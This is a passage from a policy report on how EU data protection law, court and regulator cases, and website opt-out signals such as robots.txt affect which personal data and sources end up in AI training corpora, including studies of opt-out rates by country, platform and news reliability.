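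Developers who filter for safety apply the same reasoning to harmful text. If a model trains on less abuse, it should be less likely to produce abusive sentences. The Apertus team removed toxic content for a similar reason, and Longpre and colleagues note that OpenAI reported filtering harmful content from GPT-4's training data. The GDPR does not require this, since an insult that identifies nobody is not personal data. Safety filtering and personal data filtering overlap when, for example, people harass a named person in a forum thread.

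The regulators' case is weak on one point, because a robots.txt file doesn't show whether a site is accurate. A newspaper that checks its facts may block crawlers while the outdated directory allows them. The developer would then lose the article reporting that Ingrid Maas has retired and keep the listing that shows her as still working. The EDPB's advice to prefer reliable sources can therefore conflict with its advice to skip sites that oppose scraping. Fan and colleagues found a hint of this problem. Their filtered model was worse at resisting false claims, and they suspect that the missing newspapers were part of the reason.

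### The law barely changes what models learn

The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems thinks lawmakers are giving up on the test. In *AI* (2026), published by noyb, the organisation he leads, he accuses EU governments of "digital expropriation". On 21 October 2026, those governments approved a change to the GDPR under which, as noyb reads it, an AI company's interest in using personal data would generally override people's rights. The European Parliament still has to agree. Such a presumption would remove much of the pressure on developers to leave sources out.

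Other critics think the existing test is already too easy to satisfy. Privacy World, a blog by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, objects to counting output filters as mitigating measures, because the personal data remains in the model's weights. If such filters can change the outcome, the blog argues, the test measures the developer's effort instead of the effect on people, and compliance becomes "a defensible record of diligence". This criticism is weaker against exclusions made before the crawl.

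An objection may come too late to affect a model, even if the developer honours it. OpenAI told the British government that a model cannot yet "forget" what it has learned from a piece of data, and that reservations should therefore apply only to future training. Meta's 2024 promise covered objections submitted before training began. If Ingrid Maas first hears about AI training after a model is finished, her objection can affect only later models.

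Robots.txt also fails to exclude copies on other sites, because it applies to a website, not to a text. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their filtered corpus still contained New York Times articles, which bloggers had republished on sites that did not block crawlers.

Some crawlers may also ignore robots.txt. Longpre and colleagues mention accusations that several AI developers bypassed it to scrape publishers' sites. They caution that a company may have been fetching pages to answer users' questions rather than to train a model, in which case bypassing the file would not have affected what the model learned.

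Critics also complain that authorities do not follow through. IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus amendments to GDPR to facilitate AI training* gives two examples. Hamburg's authority dropped an urgent procedure against Meta for the sake of a consistent European approach, and the Dutch authority raised serious concerns about LinkedIn's training plans but took no further action.

### Which of these views fit together

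The Swiss researchers and the regulators can both be right, because a model that loses a small part of its corpus can keep its general knowledge while memorising less about the people on the excluded pages. Apertus is meant to achieve both of these results.

The Swiss findings could hold even if much of what Meta and Longpre and colleagues fear is true. A model's average score across general tests can stay the same even if its training data loses the only good source on a village dialect. The sources disagree more about smaller languages. The Apertus team trained on text in 1,811 languages and presents this as a strength of a model built on permitted data. The number shows how many languages permitted data can include, but not whether the data contains the jokes and slang that Meta wants from people's posts.

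Redundancy helps explain why exclusion removes little of a model's useful knowledge and why it may protect people poorly. If a dozen sister sites carry the article on Ingrid Maas and only one opts out, the model can still learn about foot rot and also learn Maas's age and street. Exclusion works best when useful knowledge is widespread and personal details are rare. That is probably common for private individuals, since many more pages explain foot rot than mention a particular vet.

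The main disagreement is over whether developers will obey opt-outs. If they don't, their models lose no knowledge and the people on the pages gain no protection, so neither the losses that Longpre and colleagues predict nor the benefits that regulators hope for will appear. The outcome could also differ between developers. A public project that obeys every opt-out may lose all the knowledge on the excluded pages, while a less careful competitor loses none.

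### Six questions on which they disagree

1. How strict is the test? noyb fears that lawmakers will empty it of content. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complains of the opposite, that regulators have read the GDPR so broadly that it has become a "law of everything". The stricter the test, the more text developers have to leave out.

2. Which sites opt out? The Swiss researchers rely on small publishers to fill the gaps that large ones leave. If small publishers opt out too, there will be fewer copies and substitutes to learn from.

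3. Do crawlers and developers obey? A block in robots.txt changes a corpus only if the developer respects it, and old crawls and republished copies can bring the same text back in.

4. What knowledge is lost? General tests may miss narrower losses. Fan and colleagues found one in medicine, Meta expects models to misunderstand local culture, and Longpre and colleagues expect the training data to grow out of date.

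5. What does masking personal data do? Regulators hope that a developer can keep a page and remove the person, though a masked name does not always make the person unidentifiable. Masking every name could also damage what a model knows about public figures.

6. How does the mix of sources shape behaviour? Fan and colleagues found that filtering slightly reduced the share of news and raised the share of personal blogs. A model trained on that mix might score the same on general knowledge and still differ in tone, in political slant or in how readily it repeats a false claim.

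## How strictly courts, regulators and lawmakers apply the test

In the best-known European cases, courts and regulators have not stopped much AI training under Article 6(1)(f). They delayed it, made companies offer better ways to object, and got them to remove some identifiers. In the largest case, the company then trained on most of the text.

Most of these cases concern platforms that trained on their own users' posts, so they are only a loose guide to scraping. A platform can notify people in its app and give them a form to opt out, which a scraper usually cannot do.

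### Meta's public posts

In May 2025 a German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta planned to use posts and comments that adults had made public, including old ones, but not private messages or the accounts of under-18s. It also promised to remove direct identifiers such as names, email addresses and postal addresses. Users could keep their posts out by objecting or by making them private.

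The court refused the order on 23 May. It accepted Meta's interest as legitimate and saw no less intrusive method that would work equally well, partly because nobody can reliably anonymise that much text. In the balancing test, it gave weight to Meta's safeguards and to search engines already being able to find the posts. Training began four days later.

Public posts also contain sensitive details about people who did not write them. Relying on *GC and Others*, the search engine ruling, the court held that the prohibition on processing such data protects these people only once they ask for its removal. If a neighbour had mentioned Ingrid Maas's illness in a public Facebook comment, Meta could have trained on the comment until she found out about it and asked for it to be removed.

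This was a preliminary assessment in urgent proceedings, and another court could decide differently after a full trial. A second German case adds little, because the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected a similar application from SOMI, a Dutch foundation, in August 2025 for lack of urgency.

The Cologne court relied on safeguards that were already part of Meta's plan and did not order the company to exclude anything. Several of these safeguards had come out of talks with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta because its European headquarters are in Dublin. The commission asked for a delay in June 2024, and Meta waited almost a year. In a statement on 21 May 2025, the commission listed the changes made since then: clearer notices, an easier objection form, more time to object, de-identification, filtering of the training data and filters on the model's outputs.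 It also required Meta to report that October on how well the measures worked.

The test delayed Meta by about a year and kept some identifiers and the posts of people who objected out of its training data. Meta could still use other people's posts, including old ones and those by people who never noticed the notification.

### The posts X agreed not to use

The Irish commission got a larger exclusion from X. On 7 May 2024, X started using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, but it didn't offer an opt-out setting until July. The commission went to the High Court in Dublin on 6 August. Two days later, X agreed to suspend its use of the personal data it had processed from those posts between 7 May and 1 August. In September, X made that commitment permanent, and the commission ended the case.

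Here a regulator's action covered an identifiable body of text, including posts by people who had never objected. The dates refer to when X processed the posts, so some posts may have been years old.

The case provides less evidence about the balancing test, because X backed down before a judge could rule on it. The main complaint was also about timing, since training had started before many users could refuse. A company that offered the same setting from the first day might have kept the posts. In April 2025 the commission opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok.

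### Irish supervision before launch

Most of Ireland's influence comes from talks with companies before they release a product. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, describes these talks from 2021 to 2025. Companies take part voluntarily, and the commission tries to change a product's design before the company starts processing personal data. The report compares the arrangement to a regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. It separately discusses legal basis, the right to object and data minimisation, the three issues that most directly affect a training corpus.

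According to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, the commission dealt with about 180 AI products and services in those years. By May 2026, AI made up a quarter of its engagement with companies, and 79% of that AI engagement concerned generative AI.

The Data Protection Commission's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025) counts 97 recommendations for improvements before processing began, made to companies including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Apple, Meta and TikTok. The commission says that many companies added safeguards as a result, but it was competing for a prize and had reason to present its work favourably. The number is also hard to interpret, because a recommendation might remove a whole source from a corpus or only reword a privacy notice.

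Supervision is also separate from complaints and formal inquiries. It can change a product quickly, but it doesn't produce a ruling that other developers can use to work out how much data they have to leave out.

### OpenAI in Italy

The Italian case against OpenAI bears more directly on scraping, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's models partly on text from the open web. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The Garante then set conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain its training to the public, use consent or legitimate interest as its legal basis instead of a contract, and let people object to the use of their data, even if they had never used ChatGPT. It also had to introduce age checks.

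ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. The Garante had not required OpenAI to retrain its models without Italians' data, so the text already used in training remained part of what the models had learned from.

In late 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found, among other things, that the company had trained ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

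Developers would have learned little about the balancing test from the fine even if it had been upheld, because the Garante faulted OpenAI for not choosing a legal basis in time and did not decide that legitimate interest could never cover the training. It referred OpenAI's continuing conduct to the Irish commission because the company had by then set up its European headquarters in Dublin.

The Garante has also questioned the use of licensed data. In November 2024 it warned GEDI, the publisher of *La Repubblica*, about a deal to share its archive with OpenAI. Newspaper archives contain sensitive details and criminal allegations about many people, and the Garante doubted that GEDI had properly informed them or given them a way to object. On that view, data protection obligations remain even when a licence settles copyright.

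### France and the United Kingdom

France's CNIL accepts legitimate interest as a legal basis for scraping if developers follow its guidance. Two of its fines show the limits it has set on scraping for purposes other than language models.

In 2022 the CNIL fined Clearview AI €20 million after finding that it had no legal basis for collecting photographs from across the web for a facial recognition service. The CNIL also ordered the company to stop collecting the data of people in France and to delete the data it already had on them. The following year it ordered Clearview to pay another €5.2 million because the company had not shown that it had complied.

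The other fine was against KASPR, which sold a browser extension that revealed LinkedIn users' contact details. In December 2024 the CNIL fined it €240,000, partly for collecting the details of users who had limited who could see them. This case is more useful for text scraping because the violation depended on users' choices about visibility. A language model developer that collects pages anyone can open is in a better legal position than KASPR was.

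The UK's version of the GDPR contains the same ground. In December 2024, after a consultation on generative AI, the Information Commissioner's Office concluded that legitimate interest was the only ground available for training on scraped personal data, given how developers currently work. It was stricter about the other conditions, saying that developers should explain why they could not get the data another way, such as by licensing it from publishers who collect it directly. The office also regards scraping as high-risk, "invisible" processing, and warned that developers who tell people too little will struggle to pass the balancing test.

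That last point would matter a great deal if the office enforced it strictly, because a developer can improve its filters much more easily than it can notify everyone who appears on the pages it copied.

### What the words of Article 6(1)(f) support

Article 6(1)(f) permits processing that is "necessary" for a legitimate interest, "except where such interests are overridden" by the interests or fundamental rights of the person concerned, "in particular where the data subject is a child". Those words can support both the strict and the permissive reading.

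The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank with corporate members, is among those who favour the permissive reading. Its *Legitimate Interests for Data in AI Training* (2025) argues that legitimate interest can be the right legal basis for AI training. noyb takes the strict side. In 2025 it told Meta that it should ask users for consent, arguing that the EU's highest court had already refused to let Meta rely on legitimate interest for personalised advertising, so Meta could hardly rely on it for training. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights groups, takes a middle position and accepts legitimate interest for AI if companies apply all three conditions correctly (EDRi, 2026).

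The word "legitimate" offers little support for applying the test strictly. In October 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors. The Dutch data protection authority had previously held that such an interest could never qualify.

The same ruling is more useful to noyb on necessity. The court pointed out that the association could have asked its members before passing on their details. Meta could likewise ask its users, but it would get less text that way. Necessity therefore depends on whether less text would serve the purpose equally well, and the Cologne court thought it would not.

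Under this argument, a developer that scrapes data and has no relationship with Ingrid Maas can say it was impossible to ask her, which makes it easier to show that it needed to proceed without consent. But the lack of a relationship counts against the developer later in the test, because she has less reason to expect the processing and less chance to object.

The word "overridden" favours developers. Once a developer has shown a legitimate interest and a need for the data, the processing fails the test only if the person's interests outweigh the developer's, so a close balance would favour the developer. But the developer must also be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR, and a vague assessment of the interests of millions of unknown people may not do that.

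The comparison with advertising is weaker than noyb suggests. Personalised advertising profiles people to influence them, whereas developers training a model usually have no interest in any particular individual. The comparison still has some value, because a model can memorise a passage about someone and repeat it to strangers, which doesn't normally happen with an advertising profile.

Children are the only group the provision singles out. A crawler's operator rarely knows who wrote a comment, so giving children's interests extra weight means filtering or excluding whole sites, as the EDPB and the CNIL advise. The reference to children is the provision's most direct support for leaving pages out.

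Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, takes a strict view of the rules around the test. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises a 78-page paper that the firm commissioned from him. Korff argues that the GDPR already strictly limits automated decisions made with AI, and that exceptions in the AI Act weaken the protection of sensitive data. He is especially worried about attempts to narrow the definition of personal data. This concern is more basic than noyb's, because developers don't have to apply Article 6(1)(f) to text that doesn't count as personal data.

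On either reading, Article 6(1)(f) leaves much of the decision to regulators, which is one reason lawmakers have been arguing about a clause specifically for AI.

### How the AI clause came back

The European Commission proposed that clause in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Article 88c would have confirmed in the GDPR that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, though they would still have had to show necessity and pass a balancing test. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object as the attached safeguards.

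CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) welcomed the clause because it would remove legal uncertainty that had held back European developers. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, were less favourable in a joint opinion adopted on 10 February 2026. According to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, they saw no need for the clause, but if lawmakers kept it, they wanted clearer rules on the assessment and the right to object, and more transparency.

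National governments, which negotiate such laws in the Council of the EU, then took the clause out. Cyprus was chairing the talks, and its reasons appear in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from 17 April:

- Data protection authorities had already confirmed that AI developers could use legitimate interest, so the clause would add no legal certainty.
- The GDPR is meant to apply to any technology, and an article about AI would depart from that.
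- Highlighting one legal ground could suggest that it ranks above the others, although companies are supposed to choose the right one case by case.
- An unconditional right to object might be technically difficult to honour in AI development.

Deleting Article 88c would have left Article 6(1)(f) unchanged, and companies could have gone on using it, so Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, misdescribed this decision. The decision wasn't definitive either. The June draft still left out the clause, as Barczentewicz noted at the time, but governments postponed their agreement at the end of that month. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the Czech trade association AAVIT, reports that Germany led a group of eight countries asking for more time.

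Ireland took over the Council presidency in July. By September a leaked Irish draft contained the clause again, now numbered Article 88bis. ETUCE, the education unions' federation, complained in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the new version had lost the Commission's safeguards on children, data minimisation, transparency and the right to object. Governments approved their negotiating position on 21 October.

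Accounts of Germany's role in that decision conflict. noyb says the Council approved the AI clause with German support. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, names the same three countries but cites Rudl's outlet, so it does not independently confirm his report.

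Both accounts can be right, because governments voted on the whole package. The German objections that Rudl describes are about cookie banners and the lack of an impact assessment, and Cornelißen adds trade secrets. On AI, Germany seems to have wanted looser rules. noyb's *KI* (2026) links to German proposals from the negotiations. noyb says these would also have restricted people's rights to information and correction when AI companies use their data. The most likely explanation is that Germany supported the AI clause and voted against the package for other reasons.

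### What Article 88bis would change

| | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, April 2026 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | Available under Article 6(1)(f) | Confirmed in Article 88c | Article 88c deleted, so as today | Confirmed in Article 88bis |
| Right to object | On grounds relating to the person's own situation | Unconditional | As today | As today, with a reference to Article 21 |
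| Sensitive data picked up by accident | No specific exception; developers argue from *GC and Others* | New exception | Exception only for incidental and residual data | Same limit; delete the data, or shield it if deletion is technically impossible |

The main dispute about Article 88bis is whether it keeps the balancing test. Cornelißen describes it as allowing companies to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). On this reading, the balancing test remains because it is part of Article 6(1)(f). noyb reads Article 88bis as a general permission, under which AI companies' interests would normally prevail.

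Cornelißen's reading fits the reported wording better, and there is a precedent for it. The GDPR's preamble already names direct marketing as something that may serve a legitimate interest, but that did not decide the balance of interests when the EU's highest court ruled against Meta's personalised advertising.

But noyb's worry has some basis. According to the Cypriot note, the GDPR currently names such purposes only in its preamble, while Article 88bis would be in the binding text. A court might infer from this that lawmakers consider AI development especially valuable. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further than Article 88bis by exempting "recognised" legitimate interests, such as responding to emergencies, from the balancing test, but AI training is not one of them.

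Article 88bis would probably change little about filtering at first. A developer would no longer need to argue that building AI can be a legitimate interest, but that was already the easiest condition to meet, and the minimisation duty would still apply. ETUCE is right that something would be lost, however, because the Commission's version expressly applied minimisation to the selection of sources. A regulator could have quoted that line to a developer who wanted to crawl everything first and filter later.

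The larger difference concerns objections. Under the Commission's proposal, anyone could have objected without giving a reason, so developers would have had to keep the opt-out list that the EDPB treats as an optional safeguard. The Council's version only refers to Article 21, which, as noyb points out, would apply anyway. Ingrid Maas would still have to give reasons, and the developer could still reject her objection on compelling grounds.

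The Council would create a written exception for sensitive data, replacing a debatable comparison with search engines. The exception would cover only data that ends up in the corpus by accident, so the patient forum would stay off limits. A developer who found the baker's mention of her brother's diabetes would still have to delete it. If deletion were technically impossible, a new fallback would require the developer to keep the detail out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

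That fallback matters because removing information from a finished model is so difficult. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, which covers a February version with similar steps, objects that sensitive data could stay inside AI systems. The steps start with prevention, but a developer that filters poorly before training might later benefit because the data is hard to remove. A draft under the Cypriot presidency further limited the exception by excluding what people type into a chatbot, as Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports.

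A less noticed part of the Council's position, a new Article 25a, could affect purchased data more than Article 88bis does. As Cornelißen describes it, pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. Suppose a data broker replaced Ingrid Maas's name in the newspaper article and sold the text to a developer. If the developer could not identify her, it would not need to apply the balancing test. Developers would often find it hard to claim this for web text, since anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine and find the original article. The exemption would suit private records, such as customer emails, better than scraped pages.

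The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that its political camps were still far apart in early October. Rudl expects Parliament to adopt a position in February 2027. Parliament, the Council and the Commission can start negotiating only after that, and they could change or remove any of these provisions.

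## Which websites opt out, and how that changes the mix of sources

Big sites and established news publishers object to scraping far more often than small sites do. A developer who skips every site that objects therefore gets less text and a different mix of sources.

### The biggest sources closed first

In April 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to each of three training corpora (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma) with a random sample of the domains that appear in all three. They counted a site as restricted if its robots.txt blocked at least one crawler belonging to an AI company or a web archive. By this definition, 26.5% of the top domains and 3.4% of the random ones were restricted.

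Restricted sites held an estimated 5.0% of the tokens in C4, 5.6% in Dolma and 6.6% in RefinedWeb, up from about 1% in mid-2023. Among the biggest sources, sites with a full block held nearly 45% of the news text, up from 3% a year earlier. The researchers expected online shops and organisations' websites to make up more of the text in future.

Developers would lose much more text if they also had to obey terms of service. By the same estimates, 43% of C4's tokens and over half of those in the other two corpora came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use, though the margins of error are wide.

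The count also depends on which company's crawlers a site blocks. In the largest C4 sources, sites that blocked OpenAI's crawlers held 25.9% of the tokens, and sites that blocked Meta's held 4.1%. If each company obeyed only the blocks on its own crawlers, Meta would have lost about a sixth as much of this text as OpenAI.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined the million websites that Chrome users visit most. By September 2025, 10.6% of them fully blocked GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. HTTP Archive's *SEO* (2025), which covers millions of sites, found that 4.5% of desktop sites named GPTBot in robots.txt, up from 2.9% in 2024. Some of those sites may name the crawler to allow it in.

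Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked at FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web text drawn from Common Crawl. More than 20% of the tokens they sampled from before 2024 came from domains that blocked Common Crawl's crawler from those same pages by August 2025. That is far above the 8% of tokens that Fan and colleagues lost from the same dataset, probably in part because the 20% comes only from the million most visited domains, which block crawlers more often than the rest.

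### Five national webs

Popular sites don't represent ordinary ones well, so Lawenda tried to check the websites of whole countries. He took the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains that Common Crawl had recorded between July and September 2026, added more Polish ones from older crawls and links, and visited them all in October. Of these, 3,445,751 responded.

He counted a site as opting out if its robots.txt barred a named AI crawler from the whole site or carried the Content Signals line "ai-train=no". He also counted rarer technical signals and plain-language statements in a few standard files. He did not count rules that barred every crawler, because they aren't specific to AI. He checked his results for 300 sites against blind labels produced by a language model, and 299 matched.

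45,837 sites, or 1.3%, had opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic, with Poland at 2.08% and Slovakia at 2.94%. Sites on a global popularity list opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites in the same country. Of the 131 German sites in the global top 10,000, 31% had opted out.

These are shares of sites and can't be converted directly into shares of text. A national newspaper's site may hold as much text as the sites of thousands of small shops, so the share of tokens lost could be several times the share of sites lost.

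The lists also undercount opt-outs, because a site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler rarely appears in its archive. To measure the effect, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry, the only one of the five that publishes its full list. Of the 7,787 that responded, 4.30% had opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list from Common Crawl. The Common Crawl list therefore misses about a third of the country's opt-outs, and the size of the gap in the other four countries is unknown.

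Crawler blocking affects experiments as well as surveys. A recent Common Crawl archive already lacks the sites that block its crawler. If researchers remove the remaining opted-out sites and compare models trained with and without them, they measure only the effect of removing those remaining sites. Using archives from before the blocks partly makes up for this.

### Who writes the signal

Many opt-outs come from companies that run websites for other people. Shoptet, a platform for online shops, writes the robots.txt file for its customers. Around the end of August 2026, it began adding a line that allows search engines to use a shop's pages but disallows AI training. Shop owners can change this default. About 60% of the Czech shops on the platform have the line.

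Defaults of this kind, set by platforms and hosting companies, produce 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak one, compared with 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%. In Lawenda's statistical models, platforms account for 90% of the difference in opt-out rates between the Czech Republic and Germany, and 84% between Slovakia and Germany. National copyright law and attitudes can therefore explain little of these differences, although five countries are too few to test the effect of the law itself.

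The Slovak figure of 71% is probably too high for the country as a whole, since defaults produced 30% of the opt-outs in the random sample from the registry. Common Crawl's list omits many sites that wrote their own rules or switched on a ready-made block, because those rules often name its crawler. Shoptet's line doesn't name any crawler, so its shops stay on the list.

A filter that looks for blocked crawlers, like the one EPFL and its partners used for Apertus, would keep these shops because Shoptet's line blocks none. It's also unclear whether the EDPB's draft requires their removal, since they accept scraping for search. However, a developer collecting pages only for training would have trouble arguing that the line doesn't apply to it.

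### What a default proves about anyone's wishes

IdoSell, which hosts Polish shops, blocks AI crawlers by default, and 95.2% of its shops carry the block. Squarespace, a website builder, leaves its block off by default, and 0.19% of its live sites use it. It is much more likely that most people on both platforms never changed the setting than that nearly all IdoSell merchants oppose AI training and hardly any Squarespace customers do.

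A default therefore shows what the platform chose and that the owner has not overruled it. The owner may agree with the choice or not know about it. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent" and points out that it also applies when a platform writes no opt-out and the owner does nothing, which leaves the site open to AI crawlers. A missing opt-out is no better evidence of what the owner wants than a default one.

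In his validation labels, 43% of the files that matched no template and no other site still appeared to be machine-generated. HTTP Archive similarly found that a single plugin had produced almost 40% of llms.txt files, a newer type of file that offers AI systems a simplified version of a site.

Copyright law has not settled whether a default opt-out counts as the rightholder's decision. A Hamburg appeal court treated an image agency's reservation of rights as the photographer's, but the agency was his licensee under a contract. A shop platform has a more distant relationship with the people who write its customers' product descriptions.

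A further problem is that data protection law's balancing test weighs the expectations of the people on the page, who usually don't own the site. Suppose a woman reviews boots in a Czech online shop in June 2026 and signs with her full name. In September the platform adds its line refusing AI training. Her expectations don't change, because she doesn't know about the line. The same would be true if the shop's owner had deliberately added it.

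Under the EDPB's interpretation, the opt-out signal would affect the reviewer's expectations only if she knew about it. It is even less likely to affect the expectations of people others write about, such as the vet Ingrid Maas, who may not know the page exists.

Obeying these signals still protects the people named on the excluded pages, but that protection depends on where their names appear, not on what they want. A corpus that honoured Shoptet's default would leave out the reviewer's name, but would include it if she had posted the same review on a shop whose platform had no such default.

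### Reputable news and misinformation

The difference in opt-outs is most lopsided in news, where reputable sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses the reliability of news outlets, to assemble 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. Among sites that had a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones fully barred at least one of 63 AI crawlers and related programs, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites.

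The gap between reputable and misinformation sites has widened quickly. In archived copies from September 2023, 23% of reputable sites barred an AI crawler, and by May 2025 nearly 60% did. Over the same period, the share of misinformation sites that did so rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. Popularity doesn't fully explain the difference, because of the 14 misinformation sites in the global top 10,000 that the researchers could check, ten had no complete ban on any AI crawler.

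If a corpus drew on 100 reputable sites and 10 misinformation sites, misinformation sites would make up 9% of the total. Removing every site that bars at least one AI crawler would leave about 40 reputable sites and 9 misinformation sites, doubling the misinformation share to a little over 18%.

The calculation assumes that every signal binds this developer, even one that names only a competitor's crawler. The table shows what happens under narrower rules, using the rates that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues report for individual crawlers in May 2025. ClaudeBot is Anthropic's crawler.

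| Sites the developer removes | Reputable sites left, of 100 | Misinformation sites left, of 10 | Misinformation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 9.1% |
| Those that bar any AI crawler | 40.0 | 9.1 | 18.5% |
| Those that bar GPTBot | 47.5 | 9.5 | 16.7% |
| Those that bar CCBot | 51.7 | 9.7 | 15.8% |
| Those that bar ClaudeBot | 57.8 | 9.7 | 14.4% |

It also assumes that each site holds the same amount of text, which is unlikely. If the reputable sites that block crawlers hold twice as much text as any other site, misinformation starts at about 6% of the text and still ends at over 18%, so its share triples. If the sites that block crawlers hold less text than average, misinformation's share grows less.

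Sites without a robots.txt file make little difference to the final share. They are more common among misinformation sites (26% versus 4%), but counting them as open still gives a share of about 18.1%.

The starting ratio of ten to one is invented, but the strictest filter multiplies the ratio of misinformation to reputable news by about 2.3 whatever the real starting ratio is. If misinformation were 1% of news text, it would rise to a little over 2%, which a developer might not notice.

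Some sites also block AI crawlers at the server, even when their robots.txt file allows them. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages under the name ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the reputable news sites and a similar share of the misinformation sites appeared to block the requests. Misinformation sites are therefore less open in practice than their robots.txt files suggest. Because server blocks affect both groups at similar rates, they probably reduce the amount of news that crawlers can collect more than they change the mix of sources.

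Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar pattern using ratings from the same organisation, so the two studies aren't fully independent. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% barred GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Neutral outlets were also more likely to bar it (58.0%) than left-leaning (19.6%) or right-leaning ones (4.1%).

They also looked for the effect in real training data. In FineWeb, the larger dataset from which FineWeb-Edu comes, outlets rated high for factual reporting supplied 0.46% of the tokens in 2020 and 0.26% in 2025. Over the same period, the share from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. The direction of these changes is consistent with the calculation, but the researchers do not claim that blocking caused them. Part of the period came before AI crawlers were an issue, and the size of the partisan increase depends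 heavily on which years they compare.

Highly rated news outlets always made up less than half a percent of FineWeb, so their withdrawal can change its news coverage a great deal while barely affecting the rest. The share of FineWeb that an automatic grader classified as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Developers can correct the news mix by leaving out known misinformation sites or reweighting the remaining ones.

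### Country, language and topic

Publishers block AI crawlers far more often in some countries than in others. Fletcher's *How many news websites block AI crawlers?* (2024) covered the 15 most widely used news sites in each of ten countries. By the end of 2023, 79% of the US sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 20% in Poland and Mexico.

Later surveys suggest that the gap persists, though they sample different kinds of outlet. Tobitt's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training bots* reported in January 2026 that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites barred at least one training crawler. Daily Maverick's *SA news sites block AI scrapers at half the rate* put the figure at 30.4% for 263 South African sites in May, but its sample includes many small outlets, which lowers the average. Commbox's *The Protocol Gap* gives 7.2% for Brazil in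 November 2025, even though three quarters of the country's news sites had a robots.txt file.

The South African blocks come overwhelmingly from large, well-resourced publishers, while community papers and local-language outlets remain almost entirely open. This supports, at least for now, Fan and colleagues' expectation that smaller publishers will fill the gaps left by large ones. It also means that smaller outlets supply more of the training text without having clearly decided to. A publisher might also stay open knowingly, because South African publishers fear that blocking AI companies will make them less visible online (Davis, 2026).

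Languages with the most text have so far lost the most. When EPFL and its partners filtered the Apertus data, English lost more tokens than the other languages, and the remaining losses were mainly in widely used European languages. Smaller languages' share of the data therefore rose slightly. But because these languages have less text, one company's decision can affect a large part of it. The Apertus team used robots.txt files from January 2025, long before Shoptet changed its default. A filter that recognised the new robots.txt line would now remove most Czech and Slovak shops on that platform.

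The same default disrupts the pattern of opt-outs by topic. Among the million most visited sites, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 14% of news and entertainment sites barred GPTBot, compared with 9.0% of education sites and 4.0% of shops. These figures suggest that online shops would be among the last sources to disappear from a corpus, but a year later they made up most of the opt-outs on the Czech list.

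## Whether crawlers and developers respect objections

Like every other opt-out, Shoptet's new line keeps a shop's pages out of a corpus only if a crawler stays away from the site or a developer deletes the pages it already has. Researchers can check whether a crawler stayed away much more easily than whether a developer deleted pages, because a website's server records every visit.

AI companies run several kinds of crawlers. Training crawlers, such as GPTBot, collect text for future models. Search crawlers build an index that a chatbot can search, and assistant crawlers fetch pages to answer a user's question. Training crawlers have the most direct effect on what a model learns, but most of the recent tests examine assistant crawlers.

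### Training crawlers that give their names

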